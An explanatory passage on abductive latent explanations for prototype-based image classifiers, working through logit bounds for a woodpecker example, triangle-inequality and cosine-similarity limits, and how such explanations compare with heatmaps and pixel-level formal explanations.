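An abductive latent explanation (ALE) replaces the heatmap with a list of facts that guarantee the prediction. Each fact is the similarity between a part of the image and a prototype. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build the list by adding one similarity at a time, working out what it implies about the similarities not yet listed, and stopping when the list rules out every other class.

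The woodpecker from *This Looks Like That* can illustrate the simplest version, which lists the highest concept activations. Suppose the only species are the woodpecker and the nuthatch, with two prototypes each, and each species' logit is the sum of its own two activations. The woodpecker's head scores 6.499. If the list contains only this activation, the two nuthatch prototypes could score up to 6.499 each, for a total of 12.998, so the nuthatch could still have the higher logit. Adding the wing's score of 4.392 brings the woodpecker to 10.891. Every unlisted activation is now at most 4.392, which limits the nuthatch to 8.784, so the two listed activations are enough to establish that the woodpecker has the higher logit.

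With ten prototypes per species, as in ProtoPNet, the same limit would allow a rival to score up to 43.92, and the list would have to be much longer. Geometry can tighten the limits. Suppose an image patch is at distance 0.11 from the wing prototype, and another prototype is at distance 2 from the wing prototype. By the triangle inequality, the patch is between 1.89 and 2.11 from the other prototype. ProtoPNet's formula then puts their similarity between 0.20 and 0.25, far below 4.392. Because an activation is the highest similarity over all positions, the explanation must include such limits for every position in the grid.

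The original ALEs worked only with Euclidean distance. Soria and colleagues extended them to other measures, including cosine similarity, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality. They use the angle between the vectors instead. If a patch has a similarity a with one prototype, and that prototype has a similarity b with another, the patch's similarity with the other prototype lies within:

ab ± √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

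For a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, the range is −0.22 to 0.41. The extension matters for exact pixel maps because cosine similarity splits into pixel contributions, while squared distance leaves a constant term.

An ALE avoids several of the problems with heatmaps. It doesn't divide credit, so it needs no rule for sharing a product between two factors, and its guarantee covers every combination of similarities consistent with the list. However, different lists can guarantee the same prediction, so an ALE isn't unique. It also describes only the feature map, not the pixels, so a grid position can match the wing prototype even if the vector there describes the bird's head.

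A formal explanation at the level of pixels is a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction whatever the remaining pixels contain, or for any change to them within a given limit. Soria and colleagues note that finding such sets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and that existing methods need slow calls to a solver. ALEs avoid these calls by reasoning about distances between vectors. In a prototype network built on B-cos layers, a user could use an ALE to find a short list of similarities that guarantees the predicted species, then trace only those similarities to pixels.
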